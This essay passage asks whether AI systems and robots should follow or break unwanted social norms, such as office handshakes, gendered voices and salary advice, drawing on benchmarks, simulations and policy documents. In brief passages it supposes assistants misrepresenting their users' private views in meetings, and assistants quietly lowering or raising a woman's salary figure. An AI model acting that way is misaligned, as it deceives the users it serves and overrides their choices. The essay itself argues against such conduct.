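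Language models learn norms from text, and researchers usually test them by checking whether their answers follow a list of norms. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, generated 40 prompts for each norm in an existing collection and had a language model judge the answers. When the prompt didn't mention a country, Gemini 2 Flash violated norms between people in 22% of cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. These are older models, and Cheng and colleagues say that human experts still need to check the judgments.

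Their classification separates norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system, which is useful because an office may want to keep one kind and drop the other. It also records, for example, whether a norm rests on law or on informal pressure, but not whether anyone still wants it. In some prompts a user challenges a norm, and an answer counts as a violation if it misleads the user about the norm and encourages breaking it. If an assistant encouraged someone in York to stop offering her hand, a judge working from the list might mark the answer as a failure, although most of her colleagues would be relieved.

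*NormAct*, the benchmark for robot planning, has the same limitation. It contains 550 scenes, and its designers chose the relevant norm for each in advance. A plan earns full marks only if it reaches the goal and follows that norm. In one type of scene, the norm is to give priority to an elderly person. If a planner discovered that the people in the scene disliked this custom and so didn't follow it, it would lose marks.

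The benchmark also suggests that a bigger catalogue wouldn't help much. Without guidance, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes. When the researchers supplied five norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000, compliance rose only to 24.5%. When they instead described the relevant facts of the scene, without mentioning a norm, it rose to 67.1%. The model could often infer the norm from these facts. But to recognise an unwanted norm, it would need information about what people privately think, which usually isn't visible in the scene.

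### Telling a rule from a quirk

A machine could also look at which actions people punish. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (*Reading the Room*, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms this way. They used 48 arbitrary norms that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as including a star emoji in every message or writing "drendal" instead of "and".

In each trial, a small language model joined two others that already followed one of these norms, and the three discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer got more answers right when it could read the others' reasoning, but they shared it only if the newcomer's last message had followed the norm. Otherwise, they sent an unhelpful reply such as "No response." The newcomer only watched at first, then took part more and more often over 50 questions.

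With only a record of its last ten discussions, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norm, and so did Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, under the same conditions. The newcomer followed the norm more often when the researchers added a separate step that rewrote its messages to fit. The most successful version just edited each message to resemble transcripts of the other models' discussions, and it followed the norm about 61% of the time.

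Wynn and colleagues then gave the established models personal habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular word. The newcomer copied these as well. In one trial, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the system inferred a rule that also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Generally, the better a model followed the norm, the more irrelevant habits it copied.

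The models still copied habits, though less often, when copying left less room for their answers. The researchers limited replies to 200 words and introduced habits that used up the space, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, by more than half for the model that had been best at following norms. Wynn and colleagues point out that children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them.

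An office robot with this weakness might see one manager bow slightly as he shakes hands, and start bowing to everybody. It could turn a harmless quirk into a custom, and later into a norm that people want to abandon.

Even a machine that read punishments perfectly could solve only part of the problem. In Hull nobody minds if a colleague refuses a handshake, so the machine could infer that the custom was no longer enforced. In York and Leeds people frown at someone who refuses, so the machine couldn't tell the two apart by their punishments. The experiment also rewards the newcomer for following any norm that the others enforce, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the newcomer could recognise an unwanted norm.

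### Can a language model guess what people privately think?

An AI assistant listening to meetings in York might try to judge from the conversation how many people wanted to stop shaking hands. An experiment with simulated groups suggests it would guess too low. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, simulated 100 discussions about policies such as a compulsory return to the office. Each group contained 20 agents running on the same language model. YS gave 16 of them a private opinion against the policy and 4 an opinion in favour. YS also told the 16 opponents that most of the others seemed to support the policy, and instructed them to share their thoughts while fitting in.

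YS tested eight models. In the group discussion, 64% to 94% of the opponents made supportive or neutral remarks, depending on the model. Without either the goal of fitting in or the description of what others seemed to think, 52% to 92% still conformed. These figures are rough because a program classified the remarks by keyword and counted neutral ones as conforming.

After the discussion, the opponents privately estimated what share of the group opposed the policy. The correct answer was 80%, but agents running on GPT-4o-mini estimated 66% on average, and those running on GPT-4o estimated 49%. (YS reports an average of 42% for a third model, Kimi-K2.7, but also reports that almost none of its agents guessed below 50%. These results can't both be right.) The agents mistook polite remarks for sincere support, much as an employee in York would.

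The findings also suggest that AI assistants could misrepresent the people they speak for. If everyone in York sent an assistant to a meeting about greetings, the assistants might all praise the handshake even though their users had said they hated it.

A designer might try using a simulated office to find out how easily a norm would collapse. YS tested this by adding a message from a norm entrepreneur, someone who breaks a norm early and so signals to others that they may break it too. The message expressed serious concerns and asked whether anyone else had them. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the discussions for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o.

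In another version, the message cited an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group was opposed. With GPT-4o, this worked in only 25% of discussions, fewer than when the message gave no figures. The Saudi husbands, by contrast, became more willing to act when they learned the true figure. The comparison is loose because YS didn't run the same discussions with people, but it gives little reason to trust a simulated office to predict what would happen in a real one.

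### When should a machine stop following a norm?

Even when people start to drop a norm openly, a machine that watches them has to decide when to follow. A colleague who declines to shake hands may just be rude, or she may be a norm entrepreneur whom everyone will soon imitate. A robot that stops shaking hands too soon offends people who still value the custom, but one that stops too late helps sustain a custom the office is trying to abandon.

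The designer can treat this as a problem of probability. Suppose that 5% of people break a norm when it is stable and 25% break it when the community is abandoning it. Before looking, the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the community is abandoning the norm, which is odds of 1 to 9. The robot then observes 20 people, of whom k break the norm. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the community is abandoning it become

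1/9 × (0.25/0.05)^k × (0.75/0.95)^(20 − k).

Each person who breaks the norm multiplies the odds by 5, and each person who keeps it multiplies them by about 0.79. If 2 people break it, the odds are 1/9 × 25 × 0.0142 = 0.039, which is a probability of about 4%. If 5 people break it, the odds are 1/9 × 3,125 × 0.0288 = 10, which is a probability of about 91%.

| People out of 20 who break the norm | Chance that the community is abandoning it |
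|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 91% |

A community with a stable norm would produce one rule-breaker on average, while a community abandoning the norm would produce five. Finding two therefore makes abandonment less likely than it seemed at the start.

How sure the robot should be before it switches depends on the cost of each mistake. Let E be the cost of moving too early, L the cost of moving too late, and p the probability that the community is abandoning the norm. Switching has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, because it is a mistake only if the norm is stable. Staying has an expected cost of pL. Switching is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)E, which means when

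p > E / (E + L).

| Cost of each mistake | Switch when p is above | People out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving late is five times as costly | 17% | 3 |
| Both are equally costly | 50% | 4 |
| Moving early is four times as costly | 80% | 5 |

A rough estimate of the harm from switching early or late is enough in this example, because even a large change in the estimate moves the switching point by only one or two people. The harm from switching early is mostly the discomfort and lost trust that follow when a machine breaks a norm. The harm from switching late depends on how much weight people give to a machine's conduct, so a robot that they mostly ignore can wait.

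The calculation is more sensitive to other assumptions. Lowering the initial chance from 10% to 2% would lower the probability after five rule-breakers from 91% to about 65%. The formula also assumes that the 20 people decide independently. If the five who refuse are teammates who made the decision together, their refusals are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Repeated checks can also lead the robot to switch by mistake. Suppose it switches whenever at least 4 people out of 20 break the norm. If the norm is stable, this happens by chance in 1.6% of samples. But a robot that took a fresh sample every week and discarded the earlier ones would have a better than even chance of switching by mistake within a year. It should combine each week's observations with the previous ones, giving older ones less weight so that it can still detect a real change.

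### When opinions change before behaviour

This method assumes that people's behaviour changes when their opinions do. In York, 80% of the staff no longer think people ought to shake hands, but 90% still do it. A robot that watches 20 of them will typically see 2 refuse, and will calculate a 4% chance that the office is abandoning the custom. That may be a fair forecast of next week's greetings, but it misses the change in the staff's opinions.

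Watching more greetings won't help the robot tell whether an office is like York or like Leeds. People refuse handshakes at the same 10% rate in both, so each refusal multiplies the odds of one kind of office over the other by 0.10/0.10 = 1, and each handshake multiplies them by 0.90/0.90 = 1. The odds after a thousand greetings are the same as they were at the start.

If the robot waits for behaviour in York to change before it stops shaking hands, it may stop too late to make much difference. If the tipping point in York is about 25%, as it was in Centola and colleagues' experiment, the staff may be able to finish the change by themselves once a quarter of them have stopped. The robot's handshakes do more harm earlier, when only a few people are willing to go first and too little behaviour has changed for the robot to stop.

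Anonymous questions can detect the difference much sooner. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that an office is like York and a 90% chance that it is like Leeds, and asks 20 people whether they think one ought to shake hands. In York 80% would answer no, and in Leeds 20% would. Each no therefore multiplies the odds of York by 4, and each yes divides them by 4. If 12 people answer no and 8 answer yes, the odds become

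1/9 × 4^12 / 4^8 = 1/9 × 256 = 28,

or about 97%. So if people answer honestly, 20 of them can reveal what a thousand handshakes would not.

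## Who may decide that a machine should break a norm?

Suppose the survey shows that only a fifth of the York office thinks people ought to shake hands. The designer now knows how few of the staff hold this view, but the staff themselves don't. She could program the robot to keep its arm by its side, but it isn't obvious that she has any right to.

### Whose norm is it?

The simplest argument for compliance is that only the people who live under a norm should change it. The staff in York greet each other every day and will have to put up with any quarrel a change causes, whereas the designer works somewhere else. She may also misunderstand what the handshake means to them.

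A norm can affect members of the same community very differently. At the company Coggins and Steinert describe, the women in charge suffer from a norm that their colleagues maintain, so leaving the change to "the community" may mean leaving it to the people with the least reason to hurry. This is a reason to give the women a larger say, but it doesn't give the manufacturer any authority to decide.

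Coggins and Steinert also argue that manufacturers have no mandate to choose norms for users. They define paternalism as overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Both decided as young adults to become academic philosophers, a risky and badly paid career, and they argue that anyone who had stopped them would have wronged them, even if they had ended up happier. They think a robot that ignores commands containing swear words does something similar on a small scale, because its users must follow a rule that somebody else chose. They worry more about robots that an employer controls, since staff may comply just to avoid displeasing the employer.

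When a company orders a robot that refuses handshakes, the manufacturer may have a mandate from the managers, but not from the staff who have to greet the robot. If the managers didn't consult the staff, they are changing their employees' custom by decree. The ban on female genital cutting in Meru shows how badly people can react to a decree from leaders they don't regard as their own.

A more serious difficulty is that if the manufacturer has no mandate to end the handshake, it has none to prolong it either. Insofar as a robot's compliance strengthens a norm, complying isn't neutral. In York, it would help preserve a practice that the staff still follow but most of them want to end.

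A defender of compliance can answer that a newcomer who follows the local custom changes little, while one who refuses starts something new. That is a fair answer for one robot in a lobby, because people may give its handshake little weight, but it is less convincing for a manufacturer that sells the same greeting to a thousand offices. The staff in Hull have already told each other that they want to stop shaking hands, so a robot that shakes hands there isn't leaving the decision to them.

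### Predictability and the speeding car

Another argument for compliance is that people need to know what a machine will do next. Driving is a good test of this argument because a vehicle that moves unexpectedly can kill someone.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have compared how automated cars and people drive. Automated cars keep to the speed limit, brake gently and always stop at stop signs. People drive just well enough to get where they are going, which often includes speeding and following too closely. Each is therefore hard for the other to predict, and human drivers have to learn one set of expectations for people and another for automated cars. Automated cars had just under 20 crashes in 2015, mostly because human drivers rear-ended slow ones.

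Some engineers concluded that automated cars should drive more like people. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton argued that human drivers don't treat traffic rules as absolute and won't accept cars that do. In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) propose a car that learns how to behave from the drivers around it. If they all consistently do something, the car probably should too. For example, a car that doesn't know it should pull over for an ambulance could learn this by watching the others.

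The same principle could make a car speed whenever everyone around it did. Nyholm and Smids object that speeding raises risks above the level people have agreed to democratically, so engineers shouldn't design cars to copy it. A car that crashes at 60 miles an hour has 44% more kinetic energy than the same car at 50, since (60/50)² = 1.44.

Nyholm and Smids suggest changing how people drive instead, for example by requiring speed limiters in ordinary cars. Drivers may complain that a limiter takes away their freedom, as one Canadian truck driver did in court. Nyholm and Smids answer that nobody has a legal or moral right to speed, so the limiter takes away only the physical ability to do it. They add that if automated cars turn out to be much safer, people who still drive themselves will have a duty to others to take extra precautions.

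Many drivers may be happy with speeding, so it may not be an unwanted norm. But the example still shows that a machine can be predictable without conforming. A car that never speeds is easy to predict once other drivers recognise it, and a robot that never shakes hands is more predictable than one that copies the custom of each office it enters. Deviation causes trouble mainly while people are learning what to expect, which can be dangerous on a fast road but only briefly awkward in an office. So predictability is a strong reason to comply only where a surprise could do real damage, and even there the norm itself may do more damage than the surprise.

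When the car keeps to the speed limit, it breaks the informal norm of driving as fast as everyone else. But a legislature set that limit, so the car's maker, unlike the maker of the robot in York, can point to a public decision, even if many drivers dislike it. Such decisions can't settle everything. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) notes that every strategy proposed so far for mixing human and machine drivers compromises values such as safety, democracy or accountability to some degree.

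### Can a pointless rule be useful?

One argument for having robots respect the handshake, even if it serves no purpose, is that a group needs some pointless rules. The best version of this argument is in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which distinguishes important rules from "silly rules". Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people, while obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, leaves nobody else materially better or worse off.

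Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips in one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, of which the men used 9. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. These rules have deep meaning for the Awá, and the paper uses "silly" only to mean that the rules have no direct material effect.

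Silly rules can be useful because they let members of a group see who cares about rules in general. Members need to know whether others would stand up for the important rules, and waiting for someone to break one of those is a riskier way to find out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated groups of 100 people, some of whom always punished rule-breakers. When an important rule applied, a person gained 1 point if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not, so being in the group was worthwhile only if more than half of its members were punishers. When a silly rule applied, the person gained and lost nothing but still learned whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers gave up a small amount in every encounter to show that they were punishers, and anyone could leave the group.

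In one test, 60% of members were punishers, but nobody was sure of that figure. A confident member starts as if she had met 30 punishers and 20 others. If she then meets someone who doesn't punish, her estimate falls only from 60% to 30/51, or 59%. An unsure member starts as if she had met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 others, so the same encounter lowers her estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and she may think of leaving. If most encounters involve silly rules, she can correct her low estimate before she has lost much.

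When silly rules took little effort to follow and applied in nine encounters out of ten, about three-quarters of the groups lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed more often or lost most of their members. When the researchers cut the share of punishers to 40%, so that people were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules also broke up sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) takes up the same idea with software agents that learn by trial and error. Wynn and colleagues list greeting rituals among the arbitrary norms that help stabilise social order.

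A robot that ignores handshakes might therefore make it slightly harder to tell how many people in an office enforce its rules. But the benefit of silly rules depends on their being only a small burden. When members were already sure how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden. If showing that one was a punisher lowered a member's payoff by 0.02 per encounter, compared with a gain of 1 when someone enforced an important rule, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed. The handshake may not count as silly, since it can pass on an infection. The norm at the company Coggins and Steinert describe certainly doesn't, because it directly harms the women in charge.

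An office also has other rules, about clothes, mugs and how to sign an email. If it has ten rules, nine of them silly, and gives up the handshake, the share of silly rules falls only from 90% to 89%. The staff also want to know what their colleagues would do, and they can't learn that from a robot's greeting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open what would happen if large numbers of machines ignored silly rules, and whether machines that enforced such rules would make the rules more rigid and less informative. Their results give a reason not to build machines that disregard every local custom, but little reason to protect a custom that most people want to drop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also think that when a machine can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first.

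### Considered values and complicity

The main argument for breaking a norm is that the community has rejected it, and that a machine should serve people's considered values ahead of their habits. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, explain why a machine shouldn't simply infer values from behaviour. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or she may be giving in to pressure, and her choices look the same either way. They want AI systems to represent the reasons behind a choice. Such a system could distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation.

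That kind of system is still mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, so for now a designer has to rely on what people tell her. But what people say at a meeting isn't always their considered view. The staff in Hull may have agreed to stop shaking hands because the first speaker was persuasive. They may also have a reason for shaking hands that nobody thought to mention, such as wanting to be kind to a nervous visitor.

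The designer can ask the staff for their reasons, and ask again after they have tried a month without handshakes. If they still object to the germs and the unwanted touching, she has good evidence that they mean it. A trial can also teach the staff about themselves. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change what a person values, and they warn that holding someone to her current values may prevent such experiences. They also cite Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a person whose values change should give some weight to her past, present and future values when she decides. On that view, a single vote should not settle the question by itself, and neither should twenty years of shaking hands.

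A maker may also have its own reason to deviate from a norm, because a maker that knowingly helps people do something wrong is complicit, even if they would have done it anyway. In *What's appropriate?!*, Lena Fiedler argues that many widely accepted norms are oppressive and that robots shouldn't blindly follow them.

A machine can do harm directly by following a norm, even though there is little evidence that its compliance makes the norm last longer. Suppose an assistant that runs online meetings has learnt from the staff to cut women off sooner than men. It wrongs the women in this afternoon's meeting, whether or not it affects how people behave next year. The masculine voice of the robot that gives instructions does no such immediate harm, so the charge of complicity depends more on the disputed evidence that compliance prolongs the norm. That charge hardly applies to the handshake, because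 there is little wrong with that norm.

A maker whose robot breaks a norm can also be complicit. If it knows that the staff will blame the woman in charge for the robot's reminders and sells the robot anyway, it bears some responsibility for what they do to her.

Fiedler doesn't think designers can avoid the problem by choosing one fixed set of manners, because these would be the manners of some particular group. She also doesn't trust a robot to adapt its manners to each person, because it might speak German to elderly women in a Berlin park but assume that a person of colour speaks English. She would rather start from values such as fairness and respect for human agency, and she encourages engineers to build robots that defy established norms. But a designer who decides what fairness requires in York is again choosing for the people who work there, and respecting their agency would mean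 asking them first.

### Deciding in advance

A smoker who wants to quit might give her cigarettes to a friend and tell him not to return them, however much she begs. When he refuses her, he is doing what she asked, so he isn't being paternalistic. A community could use a robot in the same way. For example, staff who want to stop shaking hands may know that they will still put out their hands by habit, so they ask for a robot that doesn't offer handshakes.

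Neither York nor Hull has made such a request. People in York gave their opinions privately in a survey but haven't decided anything together, so a designer who acts on the results without telling them is guessing what they would have agreed to. The staff in Hull have agreed to stop, but nobody asked them whether a robot should help. Acting on a community's stated values is less paternalistic than acting on the designer's own, but it isn't the same as following the community's instructions.

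The comparison has a weakness even where people have voted for the robot, because the smoker binds only herself. If 80 people out of 100 vote for it, they also bind the other 20, anyone who joins the company later and every visitor.

When staff vote to give up handshakes, how much agreement they need depends on what their robot will do. If it only stops shaking hands itself, those who like the custom can still shake hands with each other, and a simple majority may be enough. If it interrupts their handshakes to remind them of the vote, it interferes with something they are doing willingly, and the staff should want much wider agreement first.

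The staff also need a way to change their minds. The smoker's friend has to tell a craving from a real decision to take up smoking again, and could do so by making her wait a week. An office could let the vote lapse after six months and allow the staff to cancel it sooner at any monthly meeting. The staff as a whole could then reverse the decision, but one annoyed employee couldn't switch the robot back on his own.

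### When the community is divided

Coggins and Steinert imagine that 51% of the people choosing a robot's norms want it to follow a certain norm and 49% don't. If the majority wins, almost half of these people will think the robot behaves badly.

The company could require a larger majority, but that tends to protect whatever people already do. If changing the robot's greeting requires a 75% majority and only 60% want the handshake gone, the robot keeps shaking hands. Coggins and Steinert worry that such rules protect what John Stuart Mill called dead dogma, ideas that people accept because hardly anyone questions them.

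A large majority can be badly wrong, too. White Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history, and Coggins and Steinert think a vote in those years would probably have kept it. An office where almost everyone wants women to be deferential would produce a clear result and a sexist robot. (That norm would not be unwanted in the sense used here, but it would still be bad.)

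A vote also counts mild and serious objections equally. Suppose that in an office of 100 people, 15 find handshakes painful or have religious reasons not to touch certain colleagues, and the other 85 would be slightly irritated by a robot that didn't offer its hand. If offering a handshake does 10 units of harm to each of the 15, and not offering one does 1 unit to each of the others, the majority would vote to keep a practice that does 150 units of harm when dropping it would do 85.

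People harmed by a norm should therefore have more say than people who are merely irritated when a machine breaks it. Anyone can claim to be harmed, though, and a man who hates taking orders from a woman may sincerely report extreme humiliation. But his complaint is about someone else's equal standing, whereas the woman's is about how people treat her. It is reasonable to count what a norm does to a person and to discount anyone's displeasure that other people are free of it. The man's humiliation would then not count, but an elderly client's distress still would if he took a withheld handshake as a sign of contempt.

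Nobody has a reliable scale for such things, and the designer shouldn't make one up alone. Another approach is to ask what everyone affected would accept if they could bargain. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI systems could simulate this bargaining and keep the results as rules for everyday use. The 85 would probably agree to give up the robot's handshake, because they would lose so little, and might ask for a friendly spoken greeting in return. Because this method depends on guesses about what people would say, it is better suited to suggesting a compromise that people can still reject.

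People who suffer from a norm should also have a say in how a machine breaks it. The women at the company Coggins and Steinert describe might prefer a robot with a feminine voice to one that lectures their colleagues, or might want neither if they expect to get the blame.

### Advice that suits one woman and harms others

A personal assistant has a single user, so it can't put the question to a vote. Suppose a woman asks her assistant what salary to request for a new job. She could ask for $100,000, which the employer will certainly accept, or for $110,000. She gains $10,000 if he accepts the higher figure, but loses the equivalent of $20,000 if he thinks her pushy and gives the job to someone else.

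Let q be the chance that he reacts badly. On average, asking for more pays if

10,000 × (1 − q) > 20,000 × q,

which means if q is below one-third. Suppose that employers react badly to 40% of women who ask for more, but to only 10% of men. A woman who asks for $110,000 then loses $2,000 on average, and a man gains $7,000. An assistant that cared only about each user's expected income would tell her to ask for less and him to ask for more, even if they were equally qualified.

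Advising a woman not to ask for more pay would be right for her but bad for women generally. As long as few women ask, employers will keep finding it odd when one does. If all women asked, and bad reactions fell to the 10% that men face, women would gain $7,000 on average, but the first to try would lose $2,000. Each woman therefore has reason to fear going first. An assistant that advises millions of women at once could move many of them together, which a friend or a careers adviser can't do. It could also cause them to lose money for a change they never agreed to take part in.

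Language models sometimes give women and men different advice about pay. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told four models that a user was applying for a junior or senior job in Denver, in one of five fields, and asked what salary to request. In some prompts the user stated their sex, ethnicity or a status such as refugee. The researchers repeated each prompt 30 times and compared the suggested salaries within each of these three categories.

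Of 400 comparisons, 111 (about 28%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. But only 40 of the comparisons were between women and men; most concerned ethnicity or migration. The suggestions for women and men differed significantly in 4 of 10 combinations of field and seniority for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in only 1 of 10 for GPT-4o Mini. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that models such as ChatGPT "consistently" advise women to ask for less, which goes well beyond that result.

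The differences were larger when the researchers combined several characteristics. Suggested salaries were significantly higher for a male Asian expatriate than for a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 cases. Few people would mention all of these characteristics in one question, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that an assistant with a memory may have learnt them from earlier conversations. The user might never know that they had affected the answer.

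The study doesn't show that the models were protecting women from a penalty. The models had to reply with only a number, and may have repeated patterns from their training data. The researchers didn't follow any real applicants, so we don't know from this study whether women who asked for more did better or worse, or whether the advice helped to sustain a norm. All four models are now old, and the prompts were in English and concerned a single city.

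The woman should choose whether to take the risk, because she is the one who bears it. An assistant shouldn't make that choice for her by quietly lowering the figure, or use her to oppose the norm by quietly raising it. It would be better to give her the figure it would give a man, explain that some employers may react badly, and say how strong the evidence for that is. She may then ask for $100,000 because she needs the job, and she would do nothing wrong, though one cautious request does real but tiny harm to other women.

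A user's wishes shouldn't always prevail over other people's interests. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* says that an AI agent shouldn't be able to harm others severely or permanently on its user's behalf. The manager whose assistant keeps suggesting that the only woman on the team take the minutes causes her less harm than that, but she does the extra work. The manager's convenience is a poor reason for the assistant to keep suggesting her. When a norm burdens someone other than the user, the user has much less right to decide alone whether the machine should follow it.

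### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Companies that make AI assistants have published some of their own answers. The first version of OpenAI's rules for its models included the instruction to "respect social norms and applicable law". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* shows that this instruction appeared under the aim of reflecting well on OpenAI. That aim is about avoiding embarrassment for the company, and it applies equally whether or not people want the norm.

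Later versions of the Model Spec deal more with influence over users. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version told models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company promises not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. Doing so would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which is close to the argument that a maker has no mandate.

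Anthropic relies more on its models' judgment. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it asks Claude to keep to conventional, expected behaviour by default, even when its reasoning leads to unusual conclusions. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that its nudges could affect society far more than one person's would.

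Both companies therefore see danger in a machine that tries to change what people think. But OpenAI's promises about manipulation and Anthropic's preference for conventional behaviour don't settle what a machine should do in York, where shaking hands is the convention but most people wish it weren't. They give clearer guidance on the salary. An assistant could tell the woman about the norm and how breaking it might hurt her, but it shouldn't push her to ask for more to change how employers treat women.

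## What can a designer do besides complying or deviating?

The third premise of the dilemma, that a machine must either comply or deviate, is false for some norms. A robot without arms, for instance, neither shakes hands nor refuses to. Designers can also combine compliance and deviation, for example by letting each user choose or by changing what the machine does in steps that everyone has agreed to. But no single design suits every norm, and some that seem to be alternatives turn out to be compliance.

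### Staying out of it

Abstention works if people don't expect the machine to follow the norm. For example, a visitor won't feel snubbed when a screen on a stand doesn't shake hands, and the staff learn nothing from it about how popular handshakes are.

People have to be able to see that the machine is abstaining. If a robot has two working arms and keeps them at its sides, visitors will probably think it is refusing. Even a real inability can look rude. *What's appropriate?!* explains that robots in traffic may make sounds only as warnings, so a robot on the street needs a special permit to say hello. A passer-by who greets one and gets no answer won't know that the law is the reason.

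A robot that needs arms to carry parcels can still come close to abstaining from handshakes. It can accept a handshake when a visitor offers one, so that the visitor isn't embarrassed, but never offer one itself.

### Can a voice be neutral?

A robot that speaks needs a voice, and listeners readily hear it as a man's or a woman's. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, addressed this problem in its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after an answer Siri used to give to a sexual insult. According to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*, UNESCO objected that assistants that sound like young women make women seem docile and eager to please, and asked companies to explore "genderless" voices.

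The roboticist Alan Winfield argues in Robohub's *Robots should not be gendered* that a robot can't have a gender in any meaningful sense, so giving it one deceives people.

But people may supply a gender even if the designer doesn't. In *What's in a name?*, Ladwig and Ferstl asked 40 people to name humanoid robots shown in pictures, and the participants overwhelmingly chose male names. In *How Can I Help You?*, people considered customer-service agents of undefined gender in situations designed to seem typically male or female, such as getting banking advice or asking when a bank opens. Gender stereotypes still influenced their answers, even though they saw no face or body.

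These results suggest that staff at the company whose robot gives instructions may hear an ambiguous voice as a man's if they associate giving orders with men. Abstention would then have much the same effect as compliance. Neither study tested this directly, because one used pictures and the other concerned customer service.

The company could test whether listeners hear a voice as gender-neutral before using it, but averaging their answers would be misleading. If 50 listeners out of 100 hear a man and 50 hear a woman, the voice is neutral on average, though nobody heard it as neutral. A voice that 80 of them can't identify as male or female is a better candidate. The company should also test the voice saying the kinds of things the robot will say in its job. If 10 listeners hear a man when the voice reads the weather forecast and 60 do when it gives orders, it isn't neutral for a robot that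 gives orders.

The robot could instead show its instructions on a screen. People might still think of it as male, but they wouldn't hear an authoritative masculine voice.

### Should designers use stereotypes?

If neutrality fails, the designer must decide whether to follow people's expectations. Fabio Fossa and Irene Sucameli compare four policies for conversational assistants with animated bodies. Designers could exploit gender stereotypes to make an assistant more pleasant to use, remove every sign of gender, keep only the signs that don't spread a discriminatory picture of women and men, or use signs of gender to challenge discrimination.

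Designers who exploit stereotypes might say they are only reflecting society. Fossa and Sucameli reply that this defence works only if the way people treat machines has no effect on how they treat each other. They doubt this, but acknowledge knowing of no hard evidence for such an effect. Their reply therefore has the same weakness as the first premise of the dilemma.

They also reject removing every sign of gender. Something as small as a man's hat or pink earmuffs can lead people to see a robot as male or female, and so can the robot's job. They think that even if a designer succeeded, users might find the assistant cold and stop using it. They prefer the third policy, which allows signs of gender that don't encourage discrimination.

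That policy is difficult to apply to a single robot, because one masculine voice is not discriminatory by itself. The harm comes when the robots that give orders sound like men and the robots that take messages sound like women, so the company has to look at all its robots together.

Fossa and Sucameli are sympathetic to robots that challenge stereotypes, such as a male-looking secretary in a firm run by older men, but they worry about manipulation. They suggest that designers might avoid this by telling users what they are doing and challenging only biases that society already widely condemns. Fossa also advises caution in a separate paper on such robots, although he thinks the benefits could be significant. The company with the robot that gives instructions would meet these conditions if it announced its plan, since its staff have already condemned the unequal treatment of women.

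For *Gender and Age Stereotypes in Robotics for Eldercare* (2022), Weßel, Ellerich-Groppe and colleagues interviewed 16 people who develop, market, study or use care robots. Some thought gender made no difference or mattered less than how well the robot worked. Others wanted to make robots neutral or tell users that the robots were only machines. One person in marketing had deliberately made a robot look childlike, and another explained that people are nice to children and try to support them. A third group wanted robots to be as varied as their users.

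Weßel and colleagues accept that a familiar stereotype can make an older person more comfortable, but warn that it can also lure someone into accepting a robot she doesn't want. They leave open how far designers may unsettle people for the sake of social change. Unsettling people is harder to justify in a care home than in an office, because residents live there and may depend on the robot for help, while employees can go home after work.

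### Leaving the choice to each user

UNESCO also advised companies to stop making assistants female by default. In April 2021, Apple (2021) announced that Siri no longer had a default voice and that users would choose one when setting up a device. American English users had two male and two female voices, according to The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default*, which questions how meaningful the change was. TechRadar's *iOS 14.5 gets rid of Siri's default voice* points out that Siri had been male by default in some countries, so Apple evidently hadn't needed a female default to sell an assistant.

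We can't judge the effect on the stereotype without knowing which voices people chose. Suppose 90 out of 100 users kept the female voice when it was the default, and 65 choose it now that it isn't. Most assistants would still sound female, but the company would no longer be suggesting that they should. Weßel and colleagues warn that robots tailored to individual preferences may just reproduce the stereotypes users already hold.

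Letting people choose respects them and probably causes little tension. But it may do little to weaken a norm. If a person picks an unusual voice for her phone, her colleagues have no reason to think customs are changing unless they hear it.

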